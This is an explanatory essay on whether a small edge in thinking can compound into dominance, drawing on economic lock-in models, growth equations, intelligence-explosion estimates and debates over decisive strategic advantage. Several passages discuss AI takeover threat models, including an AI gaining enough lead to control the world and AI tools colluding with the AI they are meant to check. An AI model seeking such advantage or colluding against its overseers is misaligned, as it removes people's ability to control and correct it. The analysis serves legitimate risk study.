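# Increasing Returns and Winner-Take-All Dynamics: Can a Small Advantage in Thinking Grow into Dominance?

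## The question: can a small advantage in thinking grow into dominance?

Increasing returns arise when each further unit of an input, or each further adopter of a product, adds more than the one before. Diminishing returns are more familiar, as when the tenth sack of fertiliser on a field adds less to the harvest than the first. Economists have argued over both since the nineteenth century, mostly about prices and market shares, and arguments about advanced AI apply the same ideas to thinking. Suppose a company, a state or an AI system has a cognitive edge, meaning an advantage over its rivals in the quality, speed or quantity of its thinking. A modest edge should bring modest extra power if returns diminish at every step from thought to power, but it might bring far more, perhaps dominance, if they increase somewhere along the way.

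### The case for diminishing returns

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers working on it multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes. Research productivity can therefore be calculated by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers, both of which can be measured. The paper's main example is the computer chip. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This means research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

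Other fields look similar. Yields of the main US crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk magazine article about the dispute the paper started. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown by a factor of 20 since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

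Not everyone accepts that ideas are the problem. The OECD traces the dispute mainly to the choice of measure. Bloom and colleagues ask whether constant effort yields constant percentage growth, and by that test a team that adds the same absolute amount to a crop yield every year is becoming less productive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted ideas more directly, by tracking the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined. Patents vary in importance, but Asterisk reports that the result holds when the researchers count only breakthrough patents, those that later inventions build on. Asterisk suspects that the problem lies in markets, where better firms no longer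 take customers from worse ones as readily as they did. If so, a clever firm could keep producing ideas but struggle to win customers with them.

Neither study compares a cleverer actor with a less clever one at the same time, so neither measures how much an advantage in thinking helps. But Bloom and colleagues do give a reason to expect leads to shrink. The leader works on unsolved problems, which on their account take more research effort, while the follower works on problems the leader has already shown can be solved.

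Thinkers also have to wait for things other than thought. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), puts this in terms of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps little where something else is scarce. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to be a biologist, names five such things:

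- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today.
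- People impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of thinking removes.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, extend the point about chaos to politics and business. They argue that a plan lasting years depends on the reactions of many other agents, and that beyond some point in the future even a brilliant planner predicts no better than someone using a decent rule of thumb. They expect AI to be much better at engineering than at running a company. They also argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee the power to persuade, using the example of a person trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

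The strongest form of the argument is that each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, most ideas then have to wait for a laboratory, a factory or a regulator, and extra cleverness soon stops helping with long-range strategy. If so, an actor that thinks 5% better should end up perhaps 2% or 3% stronger.

Amodei expects intelligence to run into these bottlenecks at first but then to work around many of them, for instance by designing an experiment in a dish that replaces one on a live animal. He guesses that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half the progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. As suggestive evidence, he notes that the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, and that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for some 25 years before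 anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. But he also thinks that diminishing returns will blunt the effect of AI systems improving AI systems. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, sees no argument in the essay that AI progress would stop at the level of the best humans.

### Three ways a small edge could become a large one

The opposing claim is that something between the idea and the reward magnifies small differences. This could be true even if ideas get harder to find, and at least three quite different mechanisms could produce the effect.

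A payoff is convex when the reward rises faster than the ability or quality that earns it. The extreme case is a winner-take-all contest, where being slightly better than rivals earns all or most of the prize. For example, if two laboratories solve the same problem a week apart, the earlier one gets the patent, even if it spent a fortune to gain that week and each extra dollar bought much less progress than the last. This payoff comes from a single contest and doesn't depend on earlier advantages.

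With positive feedback, being ahead makes an actor move further ahead over time. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1996), in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, contrasts coffee with software. A coffee plantation that expands ends up on worse land, so its costs rise and rivals survive. The first disk of Microsoft's Windows cost $50 million and each later one $3, so whoever sells the most copies has the lowest average cost. Users of a popular program also attract developers, who attract more users, which is a network effect. Arthur calls this whole tendency "increasing returns", but increasing returns and positive feedback are different. An input can have increasing returns without anyone reinvesting the proceeds in more of it, and then the advantage doesn't compound. Arthur assigns diminishing returns to bulk industries and increasing returns to knowledge industries, though both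 are present everywhere to some degree. An AI company seems to belong to both categories, since it sells software and consumes large amounts of chips and electricity.

Lock-in keeps a leader in front after its original edge has gone, because switching takes money and effort. Arthur reckons that a new product often has to be two or three times better in some respect (price, speed or convenience) to dislodge a locked-in rival, so a newcomer with a 5% edge would usually fail. Lock-in can therefore work against the cleverer actor as easily as for it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* notes that the winning product need not be the best and may owe its position partly to chance. Arthur expects lock-in to last only as long as a particular wave of technology does.

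The three can follow one another, as when a firm narrowly wins a contract, spends the revenue on research and then keeps its customers because they stay out of habit. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a steep pay scale in a profession is no evidence that this year's winner will win by more next year.

### A 5% edge, worked through

The payoff from a small advantage depends on how the prize is divided. Suppose two firms have abilities of 1.05 and 1. If they share the prize in proportion to ability, the better firm gets 1.05/2.05, or 51.2%. If the prize goes to whoever ranks first, the better firm gets all of it.

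Many contests fall between these two. If the prize is shared in proportion to each firm's ability raised to a power *k*, then *k* measures how convex the contest is. With *k* = 10 the better firm gets 62%, and with *k* = 50 it gets 92%. The figure of 100% also assumes that luck plays no part. If chance changes the firms' performance by much more than 5%, the better firm wins only slightly more than half the time.

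The advantage could instead apply to growth. Two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 5.25%, a rate 5% higher. After 50 years the slower firm is 11.5 times its original size and the faster one 12.9 times, a lead of about 13%. The leader would need about 290 years to become twice as large as its rival. When both firms compound, a small difference in growth rates widens the lead slowly. For the lead to snowball, the gap between the growth rates must itself widen as the lead grows, as can happen under superexponential growth, where the percentage rate rises as the economy or technology grows.

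| What the 5% edge acts on | Result for the better firm |
|---|---|
| Share of a prize, in proportion to ability | 51.2% of the prize |
| Share of a prize, ability to the 10th power | 62% of the prize |
| Rank, with the whole prize for first place | 100% of the prize |
| Growth rate, 5.25% against 5% for 50 years | 13% larger than its rival |

### How large a lead is decisive?

We can also express the 13% lead as time. The 13% is a ratio lead, meaning the leader is 1.13 times as large as the follower. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present size, which is about two years and five months for a firm growing at 5% a year. The conversion depends only on the growth rate. In a field that doubles every year, the same time lead would be a ratio lead of more than five.

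Much of the argument about AI races depends on this conversion of a time lead into a ratio lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* on the point. He thinks it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. A short time lead would then be an enormous ratio lead, whereas without explosive progress it would remain a lead of months.

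In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for the AI holding it to take control of the whole world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead needed depends on the opposition, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* proposes an economic counterpart, a regime in which feedback keeps widening an economic lead until the follower cannot restore the balance.

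Sources disagree about how large an edge an actor would need to meet Bostrom's threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it may take a lead substantial enough to undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent, and that such a lead may be hard to establish. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, thinks a relatively small edge could be enough if it is in a crucial capability where attack is easier than defence. This is the same convex payoff, applied to war. Sotala adds that an AI that depends on power plants run by people gains nothing by wrecking the society that runs them, unless it can rebuild what it needs. The disagreement is more about the balance between attack and defence than about intelligence, so general arguments about returns to thinking won't settle it.

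### Two versions of the question

People who ask whether a small edge could grow into dominance often have different contests in mind. Some are thinking of competition between AI developers or between countries, and others of competition between AI systems and people.

Rival developers or countries draw on the same kind of human talent and, export controls aside, can buy similar machines. The follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products or steal its files. If the leader's advantage is a better method, it lasts until the follower learns that method. Most of the evidence from firms, armies and nations concerns contests of this kind.

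Leads usually erode when rivals copy the leader, but if an AI system thinks faster than people do, or runs as a million copies, a human brain cannot learn to do the same. People can still use other AI systems, and Barak and Edelman build their case on this. In their view, the contest that matters is between an AI that pursues long-term plans of its own and humans who have AI tools for short-term tasks such as writing code or securing a network. They imagine two companies, one with AI engineers and advisers under a human chief executive and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

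The argument holds only if the tools are nearly as capable as the AI on the other side and do the work people give them. If the AI systems on the human side share the aims of the one they are supposed to check, people can no longer rely on them to narrow the gap in thinking. Evidence about rival firms therefore applies only partly to this case. It can show how competition magnifies an advantage, but all the competitors were human.

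### What a snowball needs

A small cognitive edge can grow into dominance over time only if four conditions all hold. One of them is feedback, which the edge needs in order to compound, though a single contest for a decisive prize, of the sort Sotala describes, could be won without it.

An advantage in thinking can grow into dominance only if it produces more of something that matters, such as revenue, working weapons or new technology, despite the constraints Amodei lists, including laboratories and regulators.

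A small advantage keeps growing only if its output feeds back into it strongly enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the loops through which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If a loop has two links with elasticities of 0.8 and 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the effect dies out. If a 1% improvement led to a further improvement of more than 1%, the gains would grow with every round. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they find signs that the loops are getting stronger.

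A small advantage can grow into dominance only if it lasts. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these figures but also points to the rapid convergence of American and Chinese AI, and concludes that the advantage in resources has not become a durable gap in capability.

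The rivals must also not combine against the leader. If the firm that was 13% larger after 50 years had two such rivals instead of one, together they would be nearly twice its size.

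## Models of competing products that gain from being adopted

A cleverer firm would presumably make a somewhat better product. Economists and mathematicians have built simple models of what happens next if products also become more attractive as more people adopt them. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall suspected that one of several such firms would end up with the whole market, but he could say only that it would be whichever one "first gets a good start". Economists made little further progress on the problem until the 1980s, when Arthur treated the growth of a market as a process with random events. According to the Santa Fe Institute, four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

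### Arthur's two technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines two technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, and must choose immediately. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a fixed amount that depends on taste, plus a further amount for each earlier adopter. Earlier adoption can add value because engineers learn from use and improve the next version. Buyers know what each technology offers today but don't try to predict the future, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices.

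Suppose a fan of technology A values it at $95 more than technology B when neither has any adopters, and each adoption adds $10 to a technology's value. If B is nine adopters ahead, its lead is worth $90 and the fan still buys A. If B is ten ahead, its lead is worth $100 and the fan buys B. In general, fans buy the rival once its lead in adopters is larger than the extra value they initially place on their favourite divided by the value each adoption adds.

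Until that happens, everyone buys their favourite. A's lead therefore rises by one when a fan of A arrives and falls by one when a fan of B does, so it follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If A's lead reaches ten, the fans of B start buying A too, and every later buyer adds to the lead. The same happens to B if it gets ten ahead. Arthur calls these limits absorbing barriers. With an endless supply of buyers, the walk is certain to reach one of them eventually, and the winner's market share then climbs towards 100%.

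If popularity made a technology less attractive, buyers who naturally prefer the leader would switch to its rival once the lead reached the barrier, which would narrow the lead again. The market would end up split 50–50. The same would happen if popularity made no difference, because chance evens out over many buyers.

Even without luck, the winner may not be the better technology. If all buyers had the same taste, the first would pick whichever technology was better at the time and everyone else would follow, even if the other would have become far better with the same number of adopters. The QWERTY keyboard is Arthur's best-known real example of an inferior winner, though a disputed one. A subsidy can change which technology wins while the two are close, but a small one can't after lock-in, because the gap keeps growing. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott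 Page credits Arthur with showing that the old belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

### What an edge is worth between the barriers

If 52.5% of arriving buyers prefer A, 47.5% prefer B, and both barriers are ten adoptions away, A has a 73% chance of winning. Every order of arrivals that ends in victory for A has a mirror image, with fans of A and B swapped, that ends in victory for B. A's winning order contains exactly ten more fans of A than fans of B, so it is (52.5/47.5)¹⁰, or 2.7, times as likely as its mirror image. Since this is true of every pair, A's odds of winning are 2.7 to 1.

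If the barriers are 50 adoptions away, the odds in A's favour are (52.5/47.5)⁵⁰, or about 149 to 1, so A wins 99.3% of the time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the general formula, which has long been known in the mathematics of gambling.

The results differ because more people choose before the market locks in when the barriers are farther away. With the near barriers, lock-in takes about 90 adoptions on average, and chance can easily outweigh a preference of 52.5% to 47.5% among so few people. With the far barriers, it takes nearly 1,000. The better product is therefore more likely to win when lock-in comes later, at least if "better" means that more people prefer it.

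The formula is the same as for the contests in the previous section, with the distance to the barrier in place of the power *k*. If fans of A outnumbered fans of B by 1.05 to 1, A would win 62% of the time with barriers at 10 and 92% with barriers at 50. These percentages match the better firm's shares of the prize with *k* = 10 and *k* = 50, but here they are A's chances of getting everything.

An improvement has a different effect if it changes nobody's first choice. Suppose the two kinds of fan arrive in equal numbers and A becomes $10 better for everyone. Fans of A now keep choosing it until B is 11 adoptions ahead, while fans of B switch once A is nine ahead. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. If each past adoption were worth $2 instead of $10, the leads needed to make fans switch would be about five times as large, but A's chance would still be about 55%. A longer wait before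 one product wins helps the better product only if its quality leads more people to choose it in the meantime.

### The Pólya urn

Arthur's buyers ignore popularity until it crosses a threshold, but in an older model, the Pólya urn, popularity has an effect from the start. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, treat the colours as two firms and the balls as their customers, so each new customer copies an existing one picked at random.

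The market shares settle down instead of the leader taking everything, and they can settle at any level. If each firm starts with one customer, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 60% chance that one of them ends up with more than 70% of the market. If each starts with ten customers, the chance is only 6.5%. The first few draws affect the final split most, because each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills up.

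In the original urn, a product's chance of being adopted next is proportional to its number of past adoptions. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study weaker and stronger feedback, and products of unequal quality. In a common version, each product has a weight equal to its quality times its past adoptions raised to a power *b*, and its chance of being adopted next is proportional to that weight. Doubling a product's past adoptions doubles its weight if *b* = 1, less than doubles it if *b* is smaller, and more than doubles it if *b* is larger.

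| Feedback (*b*) | Two equal products | One product 5% better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (popularity has no effect) | 50% each | Settles at 51.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% each | Settles at 62% |
| 1 | Any split, decided by early luck | Creeps towards 100% |
| 1.1 | One takes all | In a large market, wins from any share above 38% |
| 2 | One takes all | In a large market, wins from any share above 48.8% |

When *b* is below 1, the effect of early luck fades and only quality matters in the long run. The feedback makes quality matter more, so that at *b* = 0.9 a 5% edge has the same effect as in a contest with *k* = 10. The better product gets a larger share but does not take the whole market.

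When *b* is above 1, one product is certain to take over, and after some point its rival never gains another customer. Either product can win, and in a young market the winner depends heavily on luck, but in a large market the leader is very hard to overtake. According to a theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, if *b* = 2 and two equal products share 10,000 customers, a product with 50.6% of them has about a 98% chance of winning. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira (2009) also finds that a product with more than half of an already large market will most likely keep its lead.

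Above this point, stronger feedback makes quality less important. A product that is 5% better can come back from a share as low as 38% if *b* = 1.1, but only from 48.8% if *b* = 2. If a product's pull grows exponentially with its adoptions, being 5% better makes no difference in a large market, and whichever product is ahead wins.

### How slowly a better product takes over

The proportional case, *b* = 1, comes closest to the claim that a small edge grows into dominance. Two equal products can share the market in any proportion forever, but if one is even slightly better, its share tends to 100%. The worse product may still lead for a while if early adoptions happen to favor it, as *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) points out for a similar urn.

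A slightly better product takes over extremely slowly. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) studies a growing network in which newcomers link to existing members in proportion to quality multiplied by popularity. It shows that a member's popularity grows as time raised to a power proportional to its quality. Applied to two products, and ignoring early luck, this means that when one with a 5% quality edge has a million adopters, its rival has a million raised to the power 1/1.05, or about 518,000. The better product then holds about 66% of the market. At a billion adopters it would hold 73%, and to reach 75% it would need more than 10 billion adopters, which is more than there are people.

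In the proportional case, a small edge helps a product that starts level with its rival but does almost nothing for one that starts late. Suppose a better product joins when the network is ten times as large as it was when its rival joined. Under the same scaling, a newcomer that is twice as good catches up once the network has grown another tenfold. One that is 5% better catches up only when the network is 10²¹ times as large as it was when the rival joined, which in practice means never.

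Borgs and colleagues find that the outcome depends heavily on the quality of possible newcomers. If all newcomers are equally good, early members keep their advantage. If quality varies, better members grow faster. If the very best newcomers are rare enough, a fixed fraction of all links keeps moving to better and better arrivals, so any incumbent can be overtaken.

### Network effects and tipping

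Popularity can also matter through network effects. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, gives the example of a railway that gains from using the same track gauge as connecting railways. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed such effects in a series of papers that began in 1985. In Kattuman and Lewis's summary of this work, the market can tip towards the dominant producer if competing products are incompatible, since its growing share makes its product still more attractive. A product's appeal depends on how many people a buyer expects to adopt it as well as how many already have. Arthur notes that expectations with very little basis can come true simply because people act on them.

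Suppose two products, A and B, compete for buyers whose tastes are spread evenly, from people who would pay $100 extra for A to people who would pay $100 extra for B. If A becomes $5 better, 52.5% of buyers choose it. Now suppose there is also a network effect, which raises each product's value in proportion to its share of buyers, up to $80 if everyone uses it. A's slight lead makes it more valuable, which attracts more buyers and raises its value again. The process stops when A has 62.5% of the market, so the market doesn't tip. By then A's larger network is worth $20 more than B's, and the remaining buyers prefer B by more than A's total advantage of $25.

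If the network is worth about $95 to $105, the process doesn't stop, and A's $5 edge wins it the whole market whatever people expected at the beginning. If the network is worth much more, say $150, either product can win. If everyone expects B to win, even A's most devoted fans, who would pay $105 extra for A, will join B. The better product is therefore sure of the whole market only when the network's value is in a fairly narrow range. It has to share the market when the value is below that range, and a worse rival can keep the whole market when the value is above it.

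### What keeps a market shared

In this example, varied tastes prevent tipping as long as some buyers care more about the product than about the network. Buyers' needs can also vary. Arthur mentions two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, that shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could handle more grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

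People can also use several products at once. Suppose the network in the example is worth $150, enough to tip the market, but 40% of people use both A and B. The two networks can then differ by at most 60% of people, so the network advantage is worth at most $90. The market stays shared, although A gets three-quarters of the people who use only one product.

If the products are compatible, so that users of A can deal with users of B as easily as with each other, both offer the same network and A is back to 52.5%. A leader therefore has a reason to keep its product incompatible, while a follower has a reason to want compatibility.

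Congestion directly reduces the leader's advantage, much as poorer land does in Arthur's coffee example. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. The gains from popularity can also stop. If engineers learn all they can from a technology's use, more adopters no longer improve it, and Arthur finds that both technologies can then survive.

### From the models to actual markets

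Development economists in the 1950s argued for radical planning based on vague ideas about increasing returns. Kenneth Arrow, in the *Foreword* to Arthur's 1994 book, credits the models with making clear which assumptions have which implications. The models show that a small edge can lead to total dominance, and that a small accident can too, even for a product with no edge.

These models don't show how often either outcome occurs. In 1983 Arthur wrote that it remained to be proven whether his results apply to any part of the real economy. The technologies in his model also have no owners, whereas a real firm that was falling behind could cut its price or copy the leader. Kattuman and Lewis think that one dominant firm with several smaller rivals is probably more common than monopoly, even where network effects exist.

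Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that the strength of feedback, *b*, can barely be measured in real systems, and small differences in it matter a great deal. If *b* is 0.98, a product that is 5% better ends up with 92% of the market no matter what happened early on. If *b* is 1.02, one product ends up with the whole market, and it may be the worse one.

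## Growth models: when a head start widens, holds or closes

In the models of competing products, a leader gains from having more customers. It can also gain by reinvesting what it produces, as when a company spends its profits on research or an AI developer uses its AI to build the next version. Economists often describe this kind of growth with one equation:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*ᵖ

*Y* is the actor's size, which could mean its output, its technology or its research capacity, and the left-hand side is how much it adds per year. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the power *k* in the earlier contests. If the exponent *p* is 1, an actor twice the size adds twice as much each year, so both grow by the same percentage. If *p* is below 1, the larger actor adds less than twice as much and grows by a smaller percentage. If *p* is above 1, it adds more than twice as much and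 grows by a larger percentage, which is superexponential growth.

If two actors follow the same equation and neither trades with nor copies the other, the lead, measured as a ratio, shrinks when *p* is below 1, stays fixed when *p* is 1 and grows when *p* is above 1.

### A 10% head start

When *p* = 2, an actor that starts at size *Y*₀ has size *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and the two actors start at 1.1 and 1. By year 15 the leader has reached 6.3 and the follower 4, a ratio of 1.57. By year 18 they have reached 110 and 10, a ratio of 11.

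| *p* | Ratio at start | Ratio at year 15 | Ratio at year 18 | Time lead throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 11 | 1.8 years |

The leader's lead in time never changes. With *p* = 2, the follower takes 1.8 years to grow from 1 to 1.1, and it then reaches each later size 1.8 years after the leader, because growth in the equation depends on size and not on the date. The leader's size becomes infinite after 18.2 years and the follower's after 20, so the equation must stop describing anything real before then.

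A cognitive edge could also raise *k*, letting an actor get 5% more growth from the same resources. The two actors then follow different curves, and the time lead can grow too. If *p* is 1, the lead widens slowly, as it did for the earlier firms growing at 5.25% and 5%. If *p* is 2 and the two start equal, the one with the higher *k* is 20 times as large and 11 months ahead after 19 years.

### Harder ideas and automated researchers

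In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for ideas getting harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how people now apply it to AI. With the letters changed slightly, it is:

d*Y*/d*t* = *δL*ᵃ*Y*¹⁻ʰ

Here *Y* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* their productivity. The exponent *a* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent *h* is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − *h*, which is below 1, so the ratio lead shrinks.

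Now suppose AI does all the research and *Y* is the efficiency of its software. Doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *Y*. Putting this into the equation gives *p* = 1 + *a* − *h*. Progress therefore accelerates if *a* is larger than *h*, even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, *r* = *a*/*h*, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than is needed for the next doubling, so progress speeds up.

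### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and put *r* for AI software between 0.5 and 2, after accounting for limited computing power for experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report this range in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), along with estimates for particular kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. They think there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would be enough for AI progress to accelerate. They raise this to about 90% if AI also designs the chips and robots build the chip factories. Both figures ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

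Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating many weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. In this model AI has to improve in both efficiency, which is how much research a chip delivers on tasks AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. A million copies of a system that can't design experiments still have to wait for people to design them. If a system can do nearly everything but has no additional chips, it has to spread the ones it has over more tasks.

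Progress accelerates only if the returns are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

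The data are poor. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an EA Forum post, attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loops are too weak.

Even if *r* is above 1, a small head start may widen only slowly. If *a* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2, but *p* is only 1.1. By the time the follower has grown a thousandfold, a 10% lead has grown to 21%, and after millionfold growth it is 47%. With *p* = 2, the leader would be infinitely large by the time the follower had grown 11-fold. Accelerating progress therefore does not necessarily make a small lead overwhelming, and most of the estimates concern only whether progress accelerates.

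### What happens when the acceleration ends

Every round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks AI could shorten many of these steps but not bring them arbitrarily close to zero. If each round brings the same percentage improvement and the rounds can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before. Growth eventually levels off as the technology approaches a limit.

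A time lead is worth very different amounts at each stage. Suppose one developer is always six months ahead of another:

- While capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable.
- As the doubling time falls to one month, the ratio rises to 64, and it stays there as long as the doubling time does.
- At the limit, the follower arrives six months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1.

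The leader thus has a large advantage but must use it before the follower catches up. Ord expects AI that improves AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal at least 18 months of ordinary progress.

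The ratios also depend on the unit of measurement. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program rated 3,200 has 1.14 times the rating of one at 2,800, but its odds of beating it are about 10 to 1. The time lead is the same on either scale, because the follower takes equally long to catch up.

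### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead of months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could gain the ability to take over the world even without a sudden jump in AI progress. He starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no project could dominate, since several others would always be close behind.

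Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in the past 300 years the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

To build such a lead, a project would have to keep its discoveries secret. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with and moves furthest ahead, even though the other projects together discover far more than it does. The argument also requires that research speeds up much more than leaks and spying do. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years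 to build its first bomb.

Rivals could combine against the leader, but he expects sharing AI research to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

### The retraction

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a project is 300 ideas ahead and its rival adds 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival adds 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

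It would get there if both projects kept all their ideas secret. Kokotajlo assumes that a project's progress is proportional to the ideas it can use, which is the case *p* = 1, so the gap grows as fast as the pace of research. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind the first.

In practice a project gets many of its ideas from others. Kokotajlo considers a leader that takes 90% of its new ideas from a public pool and produces only 10% itself. The public ideas help its rival just as much, so the gap in ideas widens far more slowly than research speeds up. If the same proportions hold for the rival, the gap has grown from 300 ideas to only about 380 by the time everyone works ten times as fast, and the lead has shrunk from three years to four and a half months. At a hundred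 times the original pace, the lead is 17 days.

Kokotajlo still believes that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up, but he no longer assumes that a leader can easily keep its lead. Much depends on how much of its progress the leader makes itself. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still gain a decisive advantage. In the simple model above, a company that produced 30% of the ideas it used would be about seven months ahead when progress was ten times as fast, but by his original estimate it would need a three-year lead. It would have to start further ahead or produce a growing share of its ideas itself.

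As Kokotajlo quotes him, Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doesn't expect the same of a company. One reason may be the public pool, since a country with many laboratories produces a larger share of the ideas it uses. If that share were half, a three-year lead would still be 11 months with progress ten times as fast. Kokotajlo replies that small organisations often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. That argument depends much more on the company's political skill than on the growth equation.

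### Could one country outgrow the others?

A country might also become dominant without a war. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would intervene by force. The United States has about eight times the output of the United Kingdom, and if both keep growing at the same rate, that ratio will stay the same. Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work.

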